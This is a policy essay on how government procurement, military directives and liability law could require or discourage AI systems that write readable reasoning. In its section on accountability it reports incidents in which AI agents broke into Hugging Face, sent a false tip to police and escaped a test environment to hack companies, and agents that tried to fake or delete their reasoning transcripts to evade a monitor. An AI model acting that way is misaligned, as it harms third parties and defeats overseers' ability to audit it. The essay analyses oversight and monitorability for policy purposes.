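A government can refuse to buy AI systems that lack readable reasoning, even if no law requires it. An agency can make readable reasoning a term of the contract and end the contract if the supplier breaks that term. But suppliers can decline to bid, so the requirement works only if the buyer's business is valuable enough to justify meeting it.

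### When a buyer can move a market

Suppose a developer sells $1 billion of access to a model each year and keeps 40% as profit. A government asks for a version whose reasoning stays readable. A separate version would cost the developer $30 million a year, while changing the model for all its customers would cost $20 million in extra computation.

| Government's share of sales | Profit from the government | Developer's best choice |
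|---|---|---|
| 4% | $16 million | Give up the contract |
| 10% | $40 million | Change the model for everyone |

If changing the product for everyone cost $50 million instead, the developer would build a separate version for the larger government, and other customers would notice no difference. A buyer therefore changes what other customers get only if its business is large enough and a separate version would cost more than changing the product for everyone.

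The buyer also has to be able to check what it gets. In 1993 a US executive order directed agencies to buy computers that met the Energy Star standard, which limits the power a machine uses when idle. Makers could cheaply add the feature to every machine, and anyone with a power meter could check that it worked.

Readable reasoning is harder to check, and how much a developer has to change depends on what the government requires. A developer can store a chain of thought for one customer by changing a setting, and this wouldn't affect anyone else. But removing recurrent depth means training another model, so the developer would probably either redesign its main product or turn the government down.

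### What US agencies have to ask for

Three memoranda from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) govern how civilian agencies use and buy AI. One of them, M-25-21, covers use. For high-impact AI, such as a system that helps decide who gets a benefit, it requires human oversight and a way to appeal, and agencies must stop using systems that don't comply, according to a summary in the National Law Review.

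M-25-22 covers purchasing and applies to solicitations issued after 1 October 2025, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Vought (2025), in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tells agencies to buy "effective and trustworthy AI capabilities in a timely and cost-effective manner". An agency could argue that a model is more trustworthy if people can read its reasoning, but neither memorandum requires readable reasoning.

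Government purchasing can quickly impose a demand that no statute contains. For example, OMB's memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires new solicitations and orders for language models to include terms on truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. By May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) had turned this requirement into instructions for its contracting staff.

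GovExec (2025) reports that under M-26-04, agencies must "obtain sufficient information from the vendor" to judge whether a model complies, but should avoid demanding its weights. A chain of thought could be part of that information, since it might show a model deciding to leave out an inconvenient fact. But an agency that buys through a reseller may not get it. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) quotes OMB's warning that access will then "depend on the willingness of the actual AI developer to collaborate".

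### The reasoning summary in the GSA draft

The General Services Administration, which arranges contracts for much of the federal government, came closer to requiring readable reasoning in March 2026. Its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered any system that uses "intermediary processing such as reasoning, retrieval, or agentic processes". Such a system would have to summarise its steps from input to output in an audit trail. The minimum content included "summarized intermediate processing actions and decision points", the reasons for sending a request to one model over another, and links to sources.

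The draft had no test for whether the summary matched the computation, so an after-the-fact explanation would have satisfied it. An agency would still have had a contractual right to some account of how the system reached its answer.

GSA published a narrower draft in June. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the draft protected source code, model weights and trade secrets from disclosure. A developer that hides its model's chain of thought from customers could claim that protection.

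Suppliers still objected. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, said in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors build on another company's model and can't "compel the level of intermediate-step disclosure" that the draft required, because the big developers don't negotiate their terms. It also warned that a separate duty to keep improving the model's accuracy could force suppliers to maintain a special government version of each commercial model.

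The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government can run its own automated tests and suspend use of a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially weakens safety guardrails or degrades performance. Will doesn't mention the duty to summarise reasoning, so an agency that wants the text should ask for it separately.

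The final definitions could also make the reasoning text harder to get. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), another law firm's summary, the model outputs covered by the clause no longer include "technical system-level generated information". The March draft had excluded only technical data with no government content, such as token counts and processing times. A supplier could now argue that the exclusion covers a chain of thought.

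The right to run tests may be more useful than a summary, because an agency could use it to measure monitorability. Zava (2026) notes in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the clause also gives agencies access to a replacement model. In the March draft, this access lasted at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one, and the contractor had to make a reasonable effort to provide it before withdrawing the old model. An agency could use that time to find out whether the new model is harder to monitor. Zava recommends that private buyers copy the structure, though they lack GSA's bargaining power. If enough hospitals and banks did so, their combined share of sales might give developers a reason to respond.

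In Europe, a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission published updated model contract clauses for AI in March 2025. These are stronger on individual decisions because they require a supplier to help the public body explain how the system reached a particular result, including the main factors and what change in the input would have led to a different one. The version for high-risk systems also requires automatic logs. A supplier could meet both requirements with an attribution method and an action log, so its model wouldn't need to reason in words.

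| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Closest it comes to readable reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | In force | Human oversight and appeals |
| M-25-22 | In force | A general demand for trustworthy AI |
| M-26-04 | In force | Enough information to judge truthfulness and neutrality |
| GSA's March draft | Replaced | A summary of reasoning steps |
| GSA's final clause | In force | Tests run by the government |
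| EU model clauses | Voluntary until a contract includes them | Help with explaining individual decisions |

### The last seconds before a missile hits

A government has much more power over the makers of air defence systems. It is often their largest customer, it controls their exports, and it already pays for versions built to its own requirements. However, M-25-21 and M-25-22 exclude national security systems, so the Pentagon would have to write its own clause, and that clause would have to account for deadlines of a few seconds.

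Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy mounts on ships as a last defence against missiles. In automatic mode it works as follows:

1. The search radar detects an approaching object.
2. A computer compares the object's speed and course with preset limits to decide whether it is a threat.
3. A second radar tracks the object until it comes within range.
4. The gun fires about 75 rounds a second, while the radar follows both the rounds and the target and corrects the aim.
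5. The system judges whether it has destroyed the target, and stops or keeps firing.

The crew chooses the mode beforehand and can order the gun to hold fire. Suppose the radar detects a missile 10 kilometres away and the gun opens fire at 1.5 kilometres. These are rough distances, and the speeds are typical of a slower and a faster anti-ship missile:

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 700 m/s |
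|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to impact | 33 s | 14 s |
| Time from opening fire to impact | 5 s | 2 s |
| Time left to decide | 28 s | 12 s |
| Words an officer could read in that time | about 110 | about 50 |

At 100 tokens per second, a language model could write 1,200 tokens even in the shorter gap. But a ship may face several missiles at once, and a fast one that appears from behind a headland 4 kilometres away leaves only 3.6 seconds to decide. An officer could read about 14 words in that time, but would have no time left to act on them. Once the gun is firing, aiming corrections come too quickly for any text.

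Phalanx decides by comparing a few measurements with fixed limits, so it has no chain of thought to lose. Requiring one would add a delay and probably give the crew little information beyond the speed and course already on their screen.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012, and the current version from January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer can exercise that judgment without approving each shot, by deciding when to switch on automatic mode, where the system may fire and what counts as a threat.

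The directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some systems that defend ships and bases with people on them, as long as an operator supervises the systems and they fire only at objects such as missiles. The exemption covers defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks", in which a person couldn't approve every shot in time. These systems still need realistic testing and controls that trained operators can understand.

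The directive also applies the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which is that systems must be traceable. The people responsible for a system must understand how it works, using "transparent and auditable methodologies", data sources and documentation. This requirement concerns how engineers built and tested the system, so a developer could comply without recording, in words or any other form, why the weapon fired at a particular target.

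No revision published in 2026 seems to change these duties. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone work together and plans for it to start operating by 1 October 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The new command doesn't by itself amend the directive, but it could become a large enough user of these systems to set common requirements for their records.

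### Where words could still help

Some of the worst air defence mistakes begin long before anyone fires. In March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. Patriot had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile. The British inquiry found the classification criteria too general, because they covered many types of missile used around the world. It also criticised the rules for firing on anti-radar missiles. The jet's identification signal probably wasn't working, and the battery had limited contact with other units.

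A language model that explained its reasoning during those last seconds would probably have repeated the mistake ("fast, descending towards the battery, no friendly signal"). It could have been more useful during planning. If staff had asked a model to compare the criteria with the routes of returning aircraft, it might have written that a descending jet could meet the criteria. An officer would have had hours to read that and change either the criteria or the routes.

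The same applies to rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may fire. A model could check a draft and write out the cases where two rules conflict. Even during an attack, a model recommending which battery should respond could sometimes give a sentence or two of reasoning, because a ballistic missile fired from 1,000 kilometres away takes roughly ten minutes to arrive.

After an incident, investigators could check the weapon's log to see which criterion the target met, and the planning text might show why staff had chosen that criterion. They should also rerun the case with details changed, in case the text left something out.

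### A clause in plain words

A contract clause for an air defence system could read roughly like this:

1. The model must write its reasoning before it recommends a threat criterion, a protected zone, a change to the rules for opening fire or a choice between batteries. Item 4 gives the only exception.
2. The supplier must store the full text for five years, with the inputs, settings and model version, and give it to the buyer's investigators on request. A summary is not enough.
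3. The buyer will test the system before accepting it and before each change of model, using the settings it will use in service. A monitor must catch an agreed share of each kind of planted error. Testers will also alter steps in the text to see whether the recommendation changes accordingly.
4. A function is exempt if writing and checking 100 tokens would take more than a tenth of the time available in the fastest attack the buyer expects. An exempt function may choose only from a fixed list of actions, within limits that a person has approved. It must log its sensor data, settings and actions.
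5. The supplier must give the buyer 30 days with a new model before withdrawing the old one.

Item 4 refers to the fastest attack because an average one would give the wrong answer for Phalanx. Suppose writing 100 tokens takes one second and checking them takes half a second. Those 1.5 seconds are 5% of the time available against the slower missile, so the gun wouldn't be exempt. Against the fast missile at 4 kilometres they are 42%, so the gun would be exempt. If the planning software had ten minutes to make a recommendation, they would be 0.25%, so it would have to write its reasoning even if the supplier sold it in the same package as the gun.

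The buyer should measure these times itself, because a supplier could avoid the clause by reporting a shorter deadline. A civilian agency could use the same clause with a different first item, such as any recommendation to refuse a benefit.

### Price, bidders and text that pleases the buyer

Written reasoning would add little to the price. If an agency made 10 million decisions a year with 1,000 tokens of reasoning each, the reasoning would cost $20,000 a year at $2 per million tokens. Testing would cost more, because the agency would need skilled staff and new test cases for every model. The largest expense would come if the best available model failed the tests and the agency had to pay for a smaller one that reasons at greater length, or for a separate version.

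A strict clause could also drive away bidders, especially small firms that resell or adapt a large developer's model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement sensibly suggests that GSA negotiate terms with the main developers itself and give contractors a list of accepted models. The government could then bargain for stored reasoning once, with its full purchasing power, and small contractors wouldn't have to ask OpenAI for something they can't get. Agencies could also run models with public weights on their own computers and keep any reasoning text without the developer's permission.

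The hardest problem is that suppliers may train their models to write what the buyer likes to read. The procurement publication PubKGroup warns that reasoning traces "do not necessarily relate to the final output", so they probably can't replace an agency's own documented judgment when it chooses between bids. Paying for good-looking reasoning could make the reasoning even less related to the output, as NVIDIA found when it rewarded its driving model only for good explanations. An agency should therefore ignore the style of the reasoning and award points only for how many planted errors a monitor catches by reading it.

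## Liability, and whether it rewards or punishes keeping a record of reasoning

A government can require readable reasoning in its contracts, but a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot has no contract with the maker and can only sue. Liability law determines who pays for the harm. It also affects which records companies keep, because the same record can help an injured person win or the company defend itself.

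### What the injured person has to prove

An injured person can usually sue for negligence or over a defective product. A negligence claim requires proof that the company was careless and that this caused the injury. A product claim requires proof that the product was unsafe, and it can succeed even if the company was careful. In both cases the injured person normally has to provide the proof, but most of the evidence is on the company's computers.

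A robot might hit someone because its camera didn't detect them, because it predicted they would step aside, or because its brakes failed. Each cause is a different defect, and perhaps a different company's fault. A sentence of readable reasoning could distinguish the first two causes. A log of speeds and positions would show that the robot didn't slow down, but an expert would have to work out why.

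The problem grows when one automated system acts on another's output. The lawyer Charles (2026) points out in *The Real Problem with AI Might Be a Legal One* that the evidence linking an injury to someone's carelessness may then never have been recorded.

A developer could also use the obscurity as a defence. Negligence law generally covers only harm that a company could have foreseen, so the developer could say that nobody could have predicted such a strange chain of events. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, argues that this puts the responsibility in the wrong place, because a developer that knows its model is unpredictable can foresee that the model may hurt someone, even if it can't foresee how.

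### Whether accountability needs readable AI

*Suspicious Minds*, by the legal scholars O'Keefe and Winter (2026), argues that AI that can't be monitored undermines accountability, and that making AI more capable must not reduce people's ability to examine it. The paper starts from this year's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini escaped a test environment and hacked several companies.

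Anyone who defends their conclusion needs roughly four premises, and each has a reasonable objection:

| Premise | Objection |
|---|---|
| To hold someone responsible, a court has to know why the system acted | A maker can owe damages for an unsafe product even if nobody knows why it failed |
| Written reasoning is often the best evidence of why | It can be incomplete or false, and investigators can also use actions, outputs and reruns |
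| Without it, investigators have too little to go on | Tools that read a model's internal numbers may improve |
| Better performance doesn't make up for the loss | A narrow system can save lives, and its maker can test it thoroughly |

The Hugging Face investigation supports the middle two premises. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. They couldn't rerun the events, because even OpenAI's researchers could no longer use the main model involved, which was a research model. METR's report never mentions reading the model's internals. Without the transcripts, the investigators would have known much less about why the agents acted as they did.

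But the agents had also tried to tamper with that text. They believed a scoring program would read their transcripts, so they researched ways to fake, edit or delete them. METR found small-scale faking in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and said it might have missed better attempts. In court, either side could use this to attack the whole record. So a developer that wants its transcripts to count as evidence has to store them where its models can't change them.

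The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that overseers can also examine a system's actions and outputs, which can make up for some missing text. However, the institute's tests of leading models suggest that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than it expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

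The argument is most convincing for general-purpose agents, partly because judging their actions under the law can depend on intent. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) warns that such agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a person did them. Many of those acts, such as fraud, are illegal only if the person had certain knowledge or intent. If an agent sends a customer a false invoice, the invoice alone doesn't show whether the agent made a mistake or planned a deception. For a robot's balance controller, intent doesn't come up, and a court mostly needs to know whether the machine was safe.

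### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes it easier for claimants to win without knowing how a system reasoned. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while older products stay under a 1985 directive. The new directive counts software as a product, including AI that customers use over the internet, and makers can owe compensation even if they weren't careless.

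The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover financial loss or discrimination alone, so it could help someone injured by a robot, a car or bad triage software, but not someone who lost money in a trade, was refused a loan or lost a social media account.

If an injured person gives the court enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. Judges can protect trade secrets and can require the company to present complicated evidence in a form that people can easily understand.

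The directive also lets the injured person win some points without proving them directly:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company doesn't disclose the evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | The product was defective |
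| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| The case is too complex to prove, but a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever point is too hard to prove |

The company can try to disprove any of these. In the directive's introduction, the European Union gives machine learning as an example of complex technology and says that the injured person doesn't have to explain how the AI works to show that the case is too difficult to prove. It also says a product counts as breaking a safety rule if it lacks a logging function that the law requires. Because no EU law clearly requires logs of reasoning in words, this rule mostly protects action logs.

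### A robot on the pavement

Suppose a delivery robot hits a woman on a pavement in Lyon and breaks her ankle. She claims €40,000, and a witness says the robot didn't slow down. One version of the robot recorded its reasoning just before the collision: "Dark shape by the kerb, probably a shadow. Path clear. Continue." The other keeps only an action log with images, speeds and the software version.

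| | With the reasoning record | With only the action log |
|---|---|---|
| What the court can order | The note, images, speeds and settings | The images, speeds and settings |
| How she shows a defect | The note says the robot mistook her for a shadow, and the images let an expert check | An expert infers the mistake, or she asks the court to presume a defect because the case is too complex |
| How the maker can respond | Show that the note didn't affect the steering, or that the robot was reasonably safe anyway | Rerun the case and present test results |
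| Probable effect | A quicker and cheaper case | A slower case that she could still win |

The court can only order the maker of the second version to disclose evidence it has, and it has no note, so the presumption for failing to disclose doesn't apply. She can still rely on the presumption for complex cases, though she has to show that a defect is likely. If the street was well lit and she was standing still, the court might call the collision an obvious malfunction.

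The record could also help the maker. A note such as "person stepped backwards into path, braking" would support the argument that no robot could have stopped in time. But the images and brake data would probably show this too, so good sensor data may matter more than written reasoning in an accident like this.

A maker that deletes the data risks losing this help. The woman has three years to sue from when she knows, or should know, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible, but she usually can't sue more than ten years after the robot went on sale. A company that keeps its logs only for the AI Act's six-month minimum could lawfully delete them years before a claim arrives.

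### What the recorded data did in *Benavides v. Tesla*

A US case shows how much a record of a machine's behaviour can matter at trial, even when the record contains no chain of thought. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

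Within moments of the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", a record of what its cameras had detected. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui describe how the families spent years trying to get this data while Tesla said it didn't have it. In 2024 the families recovered the car's computer from the police and hired a hacker, who found the data within minutes in a copy of the computer's contents. Tesla later said the snapshot had been on its servers all along.

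The jury watched a video made from the data. The car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. If it was still travelling at 62 mph, it was about 1.9 seconds from hitting the vehicle and 1.3 seconds from hitting the pedestrian. The video also showed the car planning a path straight through the parked SUV.

Tesla's lawyer said the video showed that McGee could have reacted if he had been watching the road, while the families' lawyer said it showed that the car hadn't warned him the road was ending. The data could show what the car detected and where it planned to go, but not why it planned a path through an obstacle it had detected. Readable reasoning might have helped explain that.

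In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the jury awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

The missing data may have hurt Tesla as much as its contents did. According to Electrek (2025), jurors saw written answers in which Tesla had acted as if the data wasn't available, and heard an expert explain that the company had received it within minutes of the crash. Judge Beth Bloom didn't find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld it on purpose, but ordered the company to reimburse the families for recovering it. Tesla called the dispute irrelevant when it asked for a new trial, but a person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a significant effect on the verdict. Nobody can separate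 that effect from the jury's view of Autopilot.

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal is pending (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). In July the Chamber asked the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that the law shouldn't require car makers to add features that aren't standard. Florida, Alabama and Georgia also backed Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court doesn't cancel the award, they want it to reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That would make the punitive damages about $128 million and the total about $170 million.

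### Why a company might prefer no record

Companies could learn from the Tesla case either to keep crash data carefully and hand it over, or to make sure that the data doesn't exist or that outsiders can't get it. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access, and that he couldn't recover the same data from a car that crashed today.

A rough example shows how the rules of proof affect this choice. Suppose a robot maker faces 100 claims a year of €40,000 each, and its robots are really at fault in 60 of them. Suppose also that a reasoning record lets courts decide every case correctly:

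| Records and rule | Claims the maker loses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the record | 60 | €2.4 million |
| No record, and the injured person has to prove a defect | 20 | €0.8 million |
| No record, and the court presumes a defect | 90 | €3.6 million |

Having no record saves the maker €1.6 million under the ordinary rule, but costs it €1.2 million if courts presume a defect. Even with that presumption, a maker whose robots were at fault in 95 of the 100 cases would do better without a record. A presumption therefore rewards makers with safe products most for keeping records.

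The text itself creates another risk. A model may consider a dangerous option and reject it, or describe a danger that turns out not to exist. Suppose 500 robots each write one note a second for eight hours a day:

500 × 8 × 3,600 = 14.4 million notes a day

If one note in a million expressed doubt about whether an object was a person, the company would collect about 5,000 such notes a year. After an accident, a lawyer could call them ignored warnings. Knight Capital had a similar problem with 97 unread emails. The company might answer that the notes had no effect on the robots' movements, but it would then have to explain why it presented them as a safety feature.

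A record can also show that the company could have prevented the harm. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, which Henry quotes, OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitor, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. Knowing this is useful for preventing the next attack, but it is also what someone suing for negligence would want to prove. In August, 15 states demanded records from OpenAI and Alabama issued a subpoena, according to Tech Policy Press.

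There seems to be no public evidence that a developer has dropped readable reasoning to avoid lawsuits. Speed and cost are sufficient reasons to drop it. But when a company already prefers a model that reasons internally for those reasons, its lawyers may have little reason to object, although its safety engineers would have one because they lose the text they use to find faults.

### Presumptions, preservation and protected reports

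Courts or lawmakers could presume fault when records are missing, require companies to preserve the records they have, or limit how others can use those records against the companies.

Of these, only a presumption of defect directly penalises a company for having too little evidence. The EU directive partly does this by helping claimants in complex cases. A stricter law could presume a defect whenever the maker had no readable reasoning, but that would also penalise the makers of systems such as Viz.ai's stroke software, which produces none. It would make more sense to presume a defect when the maker lacks records that its system could have kept within its deadline. A balance controller could keep sensor readings and settings, while an agent that takes an hour over a task could keep its full reasoning.

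US law relies more on preservation. Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it has to preserve relevant evidence. If it carelessly loses electronic evidence that nobody can replace, a federal court can order measures to undo the harm to the other side. The court can also tell the jury to assume the lost evidence was unfavourable to the company, but only if the company meant to deprive the other side of it. The duty to preserve evidence doesn't require a company to create a record, and a model that reasons in vectors gives it less to preserve. A strict duty might even encourage a company to choose such a model.

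State AI laws do little to fill this gap. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that California, New York and Illinois require developers to report certain incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep. For serious incidents, a state could require developers to keep the inputs, the outputs, any reasoning text and a working copy of the model. A working copy would have helped at OpenAI, where investigators couldn't query the main model.

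Aviation combines compulsory recording with limits on how people can use the results. Airliners must carry a cockpit voice recorder, and US investigators use it to find out what the crew were thinking before a crash. Families who sue usually can't get the recording itself, but a judge can listen to it privately and release the parts they need for a fair trial. The investigators' official finding on the cause isn't admissible in a claim for damages. Pilots can also report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally doesn't punish a pilot for an unintentional violation reported within ten days, unless it involves an accident or a crime.

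An AI version could require general-purpose agents to store their reasoning and give it to an independent investigator after a serious incident. Injured people would get the action log as usual, and a judge could release the reasoning to those who couldn't make their case without it. This would reduce the legal risk of keeping the text but put injured people at some disadvantage. It would also need an investigator with the skills and legal powers of an air crash agency, which AI mostly lacks. Protection would work only alongside a duty to produce the text, because pilots talk to each other anyway, but a developer can choose a model that never writes its reasoning down.

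### The SAFE draft and the insurers

The effect of the SAFE AI Act draft's liability terms on record-keeping would depend on what an injured person had to prove. If they had to prove only what the model did, an action log could be enough, and a developer would gain less by having no readable reasoning. The reasoning would matter again if the developer could avoid liability by showing that it had taken reasonable care, because the reasoning might contain descriptions of the danger going back weeks.

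Insurance could have a quicker effect, since an insurer can change its terms each year. So far, some insurers have mainly tried to limit their exposure. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses, for use from January 2026, that let general liability policies exclude harm caused by generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large US insurer, has drafted a broader exclusion for some of its policies, covering almost any use of AI. These exclusions apply whether or not a model writes out its reasoning, so they don't reward readability.

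Insurers could reward record-keeping by charging less if a company stores its agents' reasoning, much as some car insurers charge less if a driver accepts a tracking device. The start-up AIUC sells insurance for AI agents alongside a safety standard that includes logging what a model does, but a company can meet a logging requirement without recording the model's reasoning.

Insurers have mixed motives, however. They want records when they set premiums, because records help them identify risky customers. After an accident, the insurer may have to pay the claim, so it has the same reason as its customer to dislike a damaging record. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association supported Tesla in the appeal by joining the *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit*. An insurer that wanted the reasoning kept would have to make storing it a condition of the policy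 before any accident.
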